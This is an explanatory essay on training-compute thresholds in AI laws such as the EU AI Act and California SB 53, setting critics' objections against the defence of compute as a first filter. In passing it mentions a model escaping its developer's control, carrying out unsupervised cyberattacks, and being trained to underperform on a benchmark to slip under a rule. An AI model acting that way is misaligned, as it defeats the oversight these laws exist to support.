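# Compute thresholds as triggers for AI regulation, and the objections of critics concerned with unreliable AI

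## What compute thresholds are and which laws use them

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set in law, above which the developer of an AI model takes on legal duties. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model. The United States introduced the first such threshold by executive order in October 2023. The European Union adopted one in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted their own.

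A hospital alarm that uses a hundred measurements of a patient to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could be trained on a laptop in seconds. If it misses many of the patients who are falling ill, and the staff have come to rely on it, people die, yet no compute threshold would cover it. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, took several hundred trillion times as many operations to train, which puts it well above the European threshold whether or not it has hurt anyone. Critics who see the main danger of AI in unreliable systems that people trust too much think the thresholds single out the wrong system. Defenders answer that training compute is a measurable stand-in for a model's general capability, and that lawmakers meant it only as an easy first test to select models for closer examination, without deciding what must happen to them.

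### Counting the operations

A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts as the model processes data. The arithmetic this takes is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, which defends the use of such thresholds, Heim and Koessler (2024) define training compute as the total number of operations over the whole training process. They warn against confusing it with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, and chip speed to how fast the car is going. The Nvidia A100, a chip built for AI work, can perform 312 trillion operations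 a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at full speed.

For language models there is a simple estimate that needs only two figures:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. Active parameters are those used to process a given piece of text, which in some designs is only a fraction of the total. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter per token. Processing a token takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more.

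Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same formula gives a rough figure of 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for the imaginary sepsis alarm, assuming it has one parameter for each of its hundred measurements and trains on a million patient records, using each record a hundred times.

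Numbers of this size are easier to compare by order of magnitude, or factor of ten. The exponent counts these factors, so 10²⁶ is ten times 10²⁵. (Legal and technical texts often write 1e25 and 1e26 for the same amounts.) Almost fifteen orders of magnitude separate the alarm from Llama 3.1 405B. Only one separates the European threshold of 10²⁵ from the American figure of 10²⁶, but that is enough to put Llama 3.1 405B at nearly four times the European threshold and well below the American one. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s running at their full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach, and 10²⁶ would take ten times as many. By Heim and Koessler's figures, the training compute of leading models has been growing about fourfold a year, and at that pace the frontier moves from the lower threshold to the higher one in about twenty months.

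Training compute is easy to estimate, but deciding what to include in the total is harder because developers keep changing a model after the main training run (pre-training), for instance by fine-tuning it on a smaller set of examples. A recital in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The American state laws count the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or "other material modifications", and do not mention synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. In 2024, they estimated that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also point out that downstream companies often do the fine-tuning, many times over on the same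 model.

A narrow count of compute makes a threshold easier to game. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) give the example of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Its developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, but the model was trained partly on the outputs of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, whose cost the figure left out. They want developers to count all the compute a project uses, except for work done purely to reduce risks to society, since otherwise safety training could push a model over the threshold. No agreed accounting standard existed when they wrote. The choice of method can decide whether the law applies to a model just below the threshold, though it hardly matters for a model at ten times the threshold.

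### The thresholds and their legal status

The table is current as of early December 2026. In it, a model's "weights" are its trained parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model. "Red-teaming" means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful.

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | Duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Notify the government of training; report how the weights are protected; share red-teaming results |
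| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10²⁵, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | In force | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model |
| European Commission guidelines on general-purpose models (2025) | 10²³, an indicative figure | Guidance, not binding law | Above it, a model normally carries the Act's basic duties: technical documentation, information for companies that build on it, a copyright policy, a summary of training data |
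| California SB 1047 | 10²⁶, with a training cost above $100 million | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | None took effect |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force since January 2026 | All: a transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
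| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶; further duties above $500 million | In force from 1 January 2027 | Largely as in California, with 72 hours for incident reports; large developers also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶; further duties above $500 million | Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; disclosure statements from January 2027, frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Largely as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |

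The American order and the Commission's guidelines use the figure 10²³ for different purposes. The order set it as a stricter threshold for models that might help someone design a pathogen. In the guidelines, it helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, meaning that it can do many different tasks and be built into many products. This threshold is only indicative, so a model that exceeds it but can only transcribe speech, for example, is not general-purpose.

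The European threshold of 10²⁵ has more force, but it is not conclusive either. Article 51(2) creates a presumption, so the provider must notify the Commission but may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Ansari (2026) reports in *Beyond Training* that none of the threshold regimes he surveyed (the European Act, the revoked American order and the emerging British code) attaches any duty to inference compute, the computation used to run a finished model.

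The three state laws share one template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (roughly, a general-purpose one) trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The amended New York text from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word. The legal definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time.

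The state laws also share a definition of "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A model that gave thousands of people bad medical advice, one at a time, would not meet this definition, however large it was. The laws are therefore limited by both the size of the model and the kind of harm, and arguments about the compute threshold concern only the first limit.

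These laws mostly require disclosure. A large developer in California must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights, and must then follow that framework. The law does not set the framework's standards. Illinois goes further and is the first state to make developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. California's bill also had an audit requirement, due to start in 2030, but its sponsors dropped it to placate opponents, according to the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

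### The revenue condition

All three states divide frontier developers into two tiers by revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short transparency report (covering details such as the release date, languages and intended uses), report incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The requirements for the framework, the summaries of risk assessments and, in Illinois, the audit apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

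The California committee's analysis lists the increase in that figure from $100 million to $500 million among the concessions to the bill's opponents. New York's RAISE Act originally paired 10²⁶ operations with training compute costs above $100 million, according to the legislative tracker MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A 2026 amendment replaced the cost test with California's revenue threshold. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

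The revenue condition spares small companies, but it also means that two developers with equally capable models can owe very different duties because one sells more. A well-funded young laboratory that had trained a model above 10²⁶ operations but earned almost nothing would owe only the basic duties. In New York even those look weak, because the clause on civil penalties names only large frontier developers. Revenue also doesn't measure what people do with a model. It may roughly track how widely a company's products are used, but the statutes count the whole corporate group's income from every source.

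### Federal preemption

It is unclear whether these US state laws will last, because a federal statute can preempt (override) them. By early December 2026 Congress had passed no such statute for AI, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still describes states as acting in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation.

The executive branch has also tried to limit state AI laws. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money for states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules. None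 of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) stresses. Pressure has worked better than litigation so far. A Utah bill with the same 10²⁶ and $500 million tests died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

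In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Their original bill would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, which is most of what the three state laws cover. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that changes this to "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand, but the full text had not appeared by the end of the month, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so her version probably has better prospects. Both versions would keep a compute threshold, because the bill covers only developers who train models above 10²⁶ operations. The bill would also leave states free to regulate the organisations that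 deploy AI and the people who use it.

### Use triggers, and three kinds of critic

Rules of that last sort usually rely on a use trigger, a legal condition that imposes duties because of what an AI system is used for, such as hiring or medical care, regardless of its size. The EU AI Act has a long list of "high-risk" uses that trigger duties, as well as a compute threshold.

Critics of compute thresholds have at least three different objections, which need different answers. Much of the industry objects to the burden. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed it unless amended. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argues that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most. Its chief economist has estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600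 billion through 2035, but this estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how fast firms would adopt AI. The complaint about burden may have some merit against state AI law in general, but it is a weak objection to a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, because hardly any small business can afford to train such a model and those with modest revenues are exempt from the heavier duties anyway.

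Others expect the thresholds to become obsolete. François Chollet, creator of the Keras programming library, wrote in November 2023, in a remark reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, that caps on the size or compute of models were like caps on the number of transistors in electronics: "It's pointless and it won't age well." The comparison is slightly off, because the laws in the table let a developer train a model of any size if it meets the duties they impose. The worry about obsolescence still applies, and California's legislature evidently shared some of it. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, though only the legislature can change it. In the same remark, Chollet allowed that "reckless deployment of certain potentially harmful AI applications" might need regulation, a view close to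 that of the critics concerned with unreliable AI.

Reliability-focused critics hold that the main danger of AI is overtrust in systems that fail unpredictably. Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct or safe results under the conditions in which people use it, and overtrust is relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. The view draws on computer scientists such as Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who has argued that policymakers too readily assume that deployed AI works, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have criticised software meant to predict people's behaviour that often does so badly. Not all of them would accept the label, and they may disagree about what to do about the largest models.

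Changes that would satisfy the other two camps would not answer their objection. A higher threshold or a single national rule would ease the burden on developers, and regular revision would keep the number up to date, but none of these changes would cover the sepsis alarm. It is a low-compute system, meaning that its training compute is far below every threshold for frontier models. At 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, it is twelve orders of magnitude below even the Commission's 10²³. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover nearly every statistical model that anyone fits on an office computer.

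## The critics' case that danger depends on use rather than training compute

The sepsis alarm is a single invented case. Critics who generalise from cases like it rely on four premises:

1. AI causes harm as part of a system in a setting: a model together with the software around it, the people who act on its output and the people it affects.
2. A FLOP count contains no information about that setting.
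3. Many of the systems that harm people took very little compute to train.
4. Regulators have limited staff and attention, so time they spend on one system is time they cannot spend on another.

The critics conclude that a compute threshold directs scrutiny to the wrong place. No single critic defends every step of this argument. Some argue only that danger depends on the setting in which a system is used, and one of the best-known critics of unreliable AI supported a bill that included a compute threshold.

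### Systems, settings and FLOP counts

Safety engineers take for granted that danger depends on the setting in which software is used. According to *Safety*, a chapter of a machine-learning textbook from Carnegie Mellon University, neither software nor a trained model can be unsafe on its own. Danger arises when software controls something physical, such as a car's accelerator, or when people act on its output, as when a clinician follows its suggestion for radiation treatment.

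In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker used this premise to criticize the new laws. She argues that a FLOP count describes one model, while the risk depends on the whole system in which the model runs. Commercial products often chain several models together, each working on the previous one's output, and when she wrote, no regulator had said whether the count covered one model or all of them. Adding up their compute could push a chain of weak models over the threshold, while counting each model separately could miss a dangerous combination. Agents, which are models that act through software tools, raise a similar problem because much of what they can do depends on those tools, and connecting the tools adds little or no training compute.

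Hooker also compares two models with identical FLOP counts, only one of which has had safety training (further training that makes a model less likely to produce harmful output). A law that infers risk from the FLOP count puts both in the same tier, although one is far more dangerous. This is a good objection to treating the count as a measure of risk. It is weaker against a threshold that only selects models for examination, since a competent examiner would notice that only one model refuses to help with a nerve agent. The European rule, with its rebuttable presumption, falls between these two approaches.

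Dinah van der Geest, who works on digital rights at the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, is more concerned with what governments do with small models. In *Bigger Might Not Be Better* (2025), she imagines an authority that screens asylum applications with a small language model. The model's opaque or biased reasoning could lead the authority to deny someone protection or keep a family apart, and the model's size would not have indicated this risk. She also cites a real case, the Dutch tax agency's simple algorithm for detecting benefits fraud. In her view, compute thresholds depend on the assumptions that more training compute makes a model more powerful and that a more powerful model brings more risk of harm.

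Her asylum example is relevant only to the assumption about harm. It shows that a system can do serious harm without being powerful, but not that extra power adds no danger. European law also addresses this case, because the AI Act lists the examination of asylum applications as a high-risk use. The three American state laws with compute thresholds have no such list.

Even someone who accepts compute as a rough guide might question the choice of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ as the threshold. Hooker found that none of the policies gave a reason for choosing its figure over a larger or smaller one. She suspects that the American order's number influenced the European debate simply because it came first. Many laws use round numbers that nobody can derive, such as speed limits, but Hooker replies that fixed limits work best when the thing they measure is stable. The distribution of babies' birth weights changes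 little from year to year, while the relation between compute and performance keeps shifting.

The American order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models. By Hooker's account, one such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it about sixfold without any clear increase in danger. A developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. A single general threshold can also catch the wrong models. Each additional language a model covers tends to require more compute, so a developer that serves many languages may cross the threshold sooner than one that serves only English speakers.

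Hooker therefore wants governments to say which risks they have in mind, so that scientists can check whether a threshold addresses them and citizens can judge whether the effort is worthwhile. California, New York and Illinois have since partly done this by defining catastrophic risk in their statutes, but the definition doesn't give a reason why a danger on that scale should begin at 10²⁶ operations.

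### Whether safety can be a property of a model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, defend the premise about settings with examples of deliberate misuse. Suppose a criminal asks a language model to write a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The text may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would therefore have to refuse to write ordinary emails too. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

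They make a similar argument about biological weapons. Most questions an attacker would ask are general questions about synthetic biology, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. They mention compute thresholds only briefly in the essay, remarking that policymakers looking for one seem to have settled on 10²⁶ "rather arbitrarily".

The argument is a reason not to rely on developers to make a model impossible to misuse. It is weaker against a threshold that triggers testing and disclosure, because Narayanan and Kapoor support some of those measures. They recommend that outside experts probe state-of-the-art models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, such as automating a complex cyberattack from start to finish. Training compute is one way to decide which models count as state of the art.

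Reliability-focused critics should also be careful about using the essay's title as a slogan. Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument mainly to misuse. They exclude overreliance on flawed models for legal or medical advice, and say that it makes sense to study models for such harms, citing an investigation which found that most models often answered questions about elections incorrectly. Their best-known argument about context was therefore not about overtrust, although this exclusion does not endorse sorting models by size.

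The phishing example depends on the model writing some text and a person doing the rest. An agent that chose the victim, wrote the email, built the web page and took over the account would have most of the relevant context. The state laws count such unsupervised cyberattacks among their catastrophic risks, and in these cases it is harder to argue that the danger lies outside the model.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed "a few exceptions", such as sexual images of children, and had said that testing models was not useless. But O'Keefe asks where it is best to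 intervene rather than where danger comes from, and the answers can differ. For example, car crashes depend on the driver, the road and the weather, but it still makes sense to regulate brakes at the factory.

In the Knight Institute's 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against what they call extraordinary measures. These tend to restrict activity because of anticipated harms, place the burden on companies that did not directly cause the harm, and bypass the normal process of government. They prefer investing in resilience, for instance through better screening of synthetic DNA orders and better security for hospitals and power grids. They also warn that keeping powerful models out of circulation could suddenly stop working if a technical breakthrough made such models cheaper to train.

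The state laws are only mildly extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria. The laws anticipate harm and place duties on developers, but legislatures passed them in the usual way and they mostly require disclosure. Narayanan and Kapoor list transparency and auditing among the measures that both they and people more worried about AI support.

### Risk thresholds in safety engineering

Nuclear and aviation engineers also use thresholds, but theirs are based on harm or failure. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) explain this approach and accuse AI companies of abandoning it. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They define a risk threshold as a level of exposure above which someone must act and below which society may accept the risk. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis,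 proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks of everyday life.

Once there is a limit for a given application, engineers can work out how reliable a protective device must be. One common scale, the Safety Integrity Level, grades devices by how often they fail when needed. The lowest level allows a failure rate of between 1 and 10 per cent, and the highest between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent. A device at the highest level cuts the risk by a factor of at least 10,000. A sepsis alarm that missed a third of the patients who were falling ill would not reach even the lowest level, however much compute was used to train it.

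These numbers make sense only for a defined task. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle. They direct this argument at capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things, and which AI companies propose as a basis for military use of general-purpose models. Applying the argument to compute thresholds is a further inference, but a natural one. A count of 10²⁶ operations doesn't give a failure rate, and no one can work one out without knowing what the model is for.

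The inference is most damaging when applied to what happens after a model crosses the threshold. SB 53 lets each developer set the standards in its own safety framework. Starr held that in a democracy an expert's job ends with measuring the risk, and Khlaaf and Myers West strongly object to letting AI companies decide how much risk the public should bear. A law could answer this objection by setting its own standards while keeping its compute threshold.

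Starr also distinguished societal risk, now usually defined as the probability of an event that kills many people, from individual risk, the chance that any one person dies in a given year. The state laws' definition of catastrophic risk covers societal risk, while unreliable medical software mostly creates individual risk. According to Starr, democratic governments weigh both. Critics concerned with reliability can therefore accept that disasters that kill many people at once deserve special attention and still object that these laws ignore deaths that happen one at a time.

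However, safety engineering has its own gap, because its methods depend on someone declaring the intended use. A hospital can seek approval for a language model that summarises radiology reports, but a person who downloads the same model to attack a water company will not seek it. Khlaaf and Myers West treat such misuse as an old problem, distinct from the hazards that safety engineers analyse. That may be right as terminology, but it doesn't solve the problem of misuse, which is what worries many defenders of compute thresholds.

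### A false sense of security

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are unreliable, but he supported SB 1047, a California bill aimed at the largest ones. In August 2024, in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, he backed it even after late amendments had weakened it. He thought it would deter careless companies and liked its protections for whistleblowers. He also thought it was too narrow, because it dealt mainly with catastrophes costing more than half a billion dollars and did little about bias, disinformation, defamation or invasion of privacy. He feared that legislators would pass it and then say, "Great, AI has been taken care of".

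In that essay, Marcus objected to the range of harms the bill covered but not to its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. He proposed passing more laws as the remedy.

Governor Gavin Newsom had a similar worry but drew the opposite conclusion, and he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he wrote that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected, as the critics do, that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, while it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one.

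Many people doubted that this was Newsom's real reason for the veto. Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" weeks earlier, and argued that he would have been even less likely to sign a version that covered small models. Mowshowitz suspected that Newsom was worried about the industry, had given in to its lobbying or was thinking of his presidential ambitions. He also quoted Michael Cohen, who said that Newsom could have told the bill's author at any point that it didn't go far enough. Mowshowitz found only one person who took any of the veto message at face value, the policy writer Dean Ball, who claimed only that Newsom did want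 to regulate AI further.

Newsom's later conduct supports the doubters. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and has no use trigger. He may have changed his mind, and SB 53 is a lighter law in other respects, but the objection in his veto message applies to it almost word for word. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does make the veto poor evidence that the argument persuaded anyone.

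The fear of complacency is a prediction about politics, and events in California that year give it little support. The legislature that passed SB 1047 also passed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, which Newsom says he signed in the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047. The test is imperfect because SB 1047 never became law, so nobody could become complacent because such a law was in place. But legislators who had just voted for a compute threshold were evidently still willing to vote for other AI laws.

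Mowshowitz also rejected the substance of the message, arguing that someone who obtains a sufficiently general model can quickly turn it to any use, and that nobody can enforce a list of forbidden uses once the developer has published the weights. He concluded that the ability to cause a catastrophe is a property of the model, and that only its developer is well placed to prevent one. His argument directly contradicts the premise that danger depends on the setting, but only for catastrophic harm, so it gives no reason to leave asylum screening or sepsis alarms unregulated.

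A related argument comes from national security and has little to do with unreliable AI. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, say that controls based on compute give "misplaced reassurance" because small models built for one task can already be weapons. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware. A small targeting model may be dangerous because it works well, so making it more reliable would increase the danger. Low-compute systems can kill people in both this case and that of a sepsis alarm that works poorly, but the two cases call for different remedies.

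### Limited staff and attention

The critics' argument depends on the premise that regulators have limited resources. Otherwise, a government could satisfy everyone by keeping its compute threshold and adding rules for small systems. Hooker describes a severe shortage of technical experts in government. If the threshold is too low, they will have too many models to examine, and if it is too high, it will have little practical effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with the number crossing each threshold increasing every year, and warns that this could strain governments' capacity to enforce the rules.

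How far scrutiny of large models reduces scrutiny of small ones depends on who does the work. Illinois makes large developers hire their own auditors, and New York charges them a share of the regulator's costs, so the threshold uses less public money in those states than the critics assume. Experts also aren't always interchangeable, since a pathogen specialist who tests frontier models might be little help in checking benefits software. The critics may have a stronger point about legislators' time, which is harder to replace.

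Even a severe shortage would not establish the conclusion. Suppose a regulator is responsible for 10,000 small systems, of which 100 are dangerous, and 20 large models, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute threshold would miss 100 of the 110 dangerous systems, or about nine in ten. But if the regulator has time for only 20 inspections, its limited attention is a reason to have the threshold, because inspecting the large models would find 10 dangerous ones, while inspecting small systems at random would find 0.2 on average.

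The critics can reply that no sensible regulator would inspect small systems at random. Suppose 150 of the small systems help to decide asylum claims, benefits or medical treatment, and 75 of these are dangerous. Inspecting 20 of these 150 would also find 10 dangerous systems on average, so a trigger based on use would do as well as the compute threshold.

The premises about settings and small systems therefore show that training compute is not enough as the only trigger. To show that it is useless, a critic would have to show that models above the threshold are no more likely to be dangerous than systems below it, which examples of harmful small systems cannot do. Hooker comes closest, because she doubts that anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale, and thinks it unclear whether compute thresholds work even for biological and cyber risks. Yet she would keep compute as part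 of a broader index of risk, and van der Geest would keep it as "one input among many". Heim and Koessler, who defend the thresholds, also call them "one tool among many" and say they are not sufficient.

Critics would dispute the assumption that half of the large models are dangerous, because much of the feared harm has not happened yet. Defenders would answer that counting dangerous systems is misleading, because one catastrophe could outweigh many wrong decisions about benefits. Both points depend on how often large and small systems cause harm and how bad that harm is, which cannot be determined from the premises.

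## The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler agree with critics that risk depends heavily on how people use a model, and that some small models could be dangerous. But their concern is large-scale harm from general-purpose models. A government cannot examine all of these models, and it may have to choose which to examine before anyone has used them or even finished training them. In 2024 they considered training compute the best basis for that choice, provided the law used it only as a first filter and left decisions about safeguards until afterwards. They say Hooker's criticism lacks nuance about compute's role as a filter and describes the existing laws inaccurately.

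### Six useful features

Heim and Koessler base their argument on six features of training compute. The most important, and by their own account the most disputed, is that it correlates with risk. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. People may also rely on it more, which would make its failures more harmful.

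Compute is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it from the model's design or from chip usage, and the result is a single number that keeps its meaning over time. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, go out of date much faster.

Training compute is also hard to reduce without losing capability. A developer who stays below a threshold by training less will usually end up with a weaker, less risky model. If the law used a benchmark score instead, the developer might train the model to do badly on that test while keeping its other abilities. Better training methods do let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary progress, not evasion. Either way, the law doesn't cover a capable model that falls below the threshold. Developers can also avoid a threshold deliberately. Ansari cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos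 identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using unusually large amounts of inference compute.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. Training runs cost millions of dollars, so engineers fix the number of parameters (N) and the amount of data (D) beforehand, and the compute (C) is roughly 6 × N × D. The law can therefore require good security during training, when thieves might already try to steal the weights. A capability evaluation cannot trigger that duty before training begins, because there is no model to test.

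Outsiders could verify how much compute a developer used to train a model. Cloud companies already bill their customers for chip-hours, so they could check a developer's total without seeing the model's design or its training data. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European, American and British arrangements all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. A company that trains in its own data centre also has no cloud provider that could check its total.

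Finally, training runs that use more compute cost more. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, chip time cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million for a run of 10²⁶. These figures assume cheap rental and leave out staff and experiments. A high threshold therefore spares start-ups and university laboratories, although this protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years.

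In a ranking of eleven possible metrics, training compute gets only "medium" for its correlation with risk. It scores well on the practical features, while metrics that track risk more closely tend to be harder to measure or unavailable before training.

### From compute to risk

The claim that compute tracks risk depends on three relationships. More compute lowers a model's loss, the amount of error in its predictions. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk.

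The link from compute to loss is the most regular, and researchers describe it with formulas called scaling laws. The link from loss to capability is less regular. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* by Pistillo and co-authors. On some other tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* cited pre-training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong.

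Capability is also only loosely linked to risk, because risk depends on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the balance between harmful and beneficial uses, the number and skill of people who want to do harm, and society's ability to cope with an attack or a failure.

The imperfections in these three links compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each link had a correlation with a strength of 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and that each step depended only on the one before. The correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk. Heim and Koessler give no such numbers, but they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

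A crude proxy can still make a good filter, because selecting a harmless model is a less serious mistake than missing a dangerous one. The first wastes money on an evaluation, while the second may leave the model unexamined until it has done damage. Dangerous models must therefore rarely fall below the threshold, but the filter doesn't have to rank the models above it correctly.

Compute works as a first filter only for dangers that take a lot of compute to create. Pistillo and co-authors give the counterexample of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules. When its users reversed its goal to search for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours, including some known biochemical agents. Pistillo and co-authors concede that dangers in some fields may take so little compute that a threshold is not a practical restriction.

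The filter argument also partly answers Hooker's complaint that governments never justified their numbers. For Heim and Koessler, the right figure depends on which models a regulator wants to see. In 2024, a threshold of 10²⁶ covered only models beyond the existing frontier, whose abilities nobody had yet observed, while the European figure of 10²⁵ also covered models at the frontier. A lower threshold would have added a margin of safety but selected many more models. Pistillo and co-authors counted over 200 above 10²³, compared with two in 2017. These are reasons to place a threshold near a given year's frontier, but they don't show that danger begins there, and Heim and Koessler don't claim that it does. They write that regulators act because such models might be very risky, even though nobody is sure that they are.

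### How the two stages work

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude metric should trigger light, provisional duties, while a more precise one can justify burdensome, lasting ones. In the first stage, compute determines which models are subject to notification, evaluation and risk assessment, plus a few precautions such as guarding the weights. In the second, the results of the evaluations and risk assessments determine which safeguards the developer must adopt, and the developer may drop any precaution that proves unnecessary. Other fields use similar filters. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and assesses ecological risk more fully only if it does.

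Suppose a company plans to release a model in Europe with the same specifications as Llama 3.1 405B. Before training starts, its engineers estimate the training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold. The chip time would cost about $27 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The company must tell the European Commission within two weeks that the model will cross the threshold, protect the weights from theft, and test the model for dangerous capabilities. A thorough evaluation would include fine-tuning the model to bring out abilities that don't show up under ordinary questioning.

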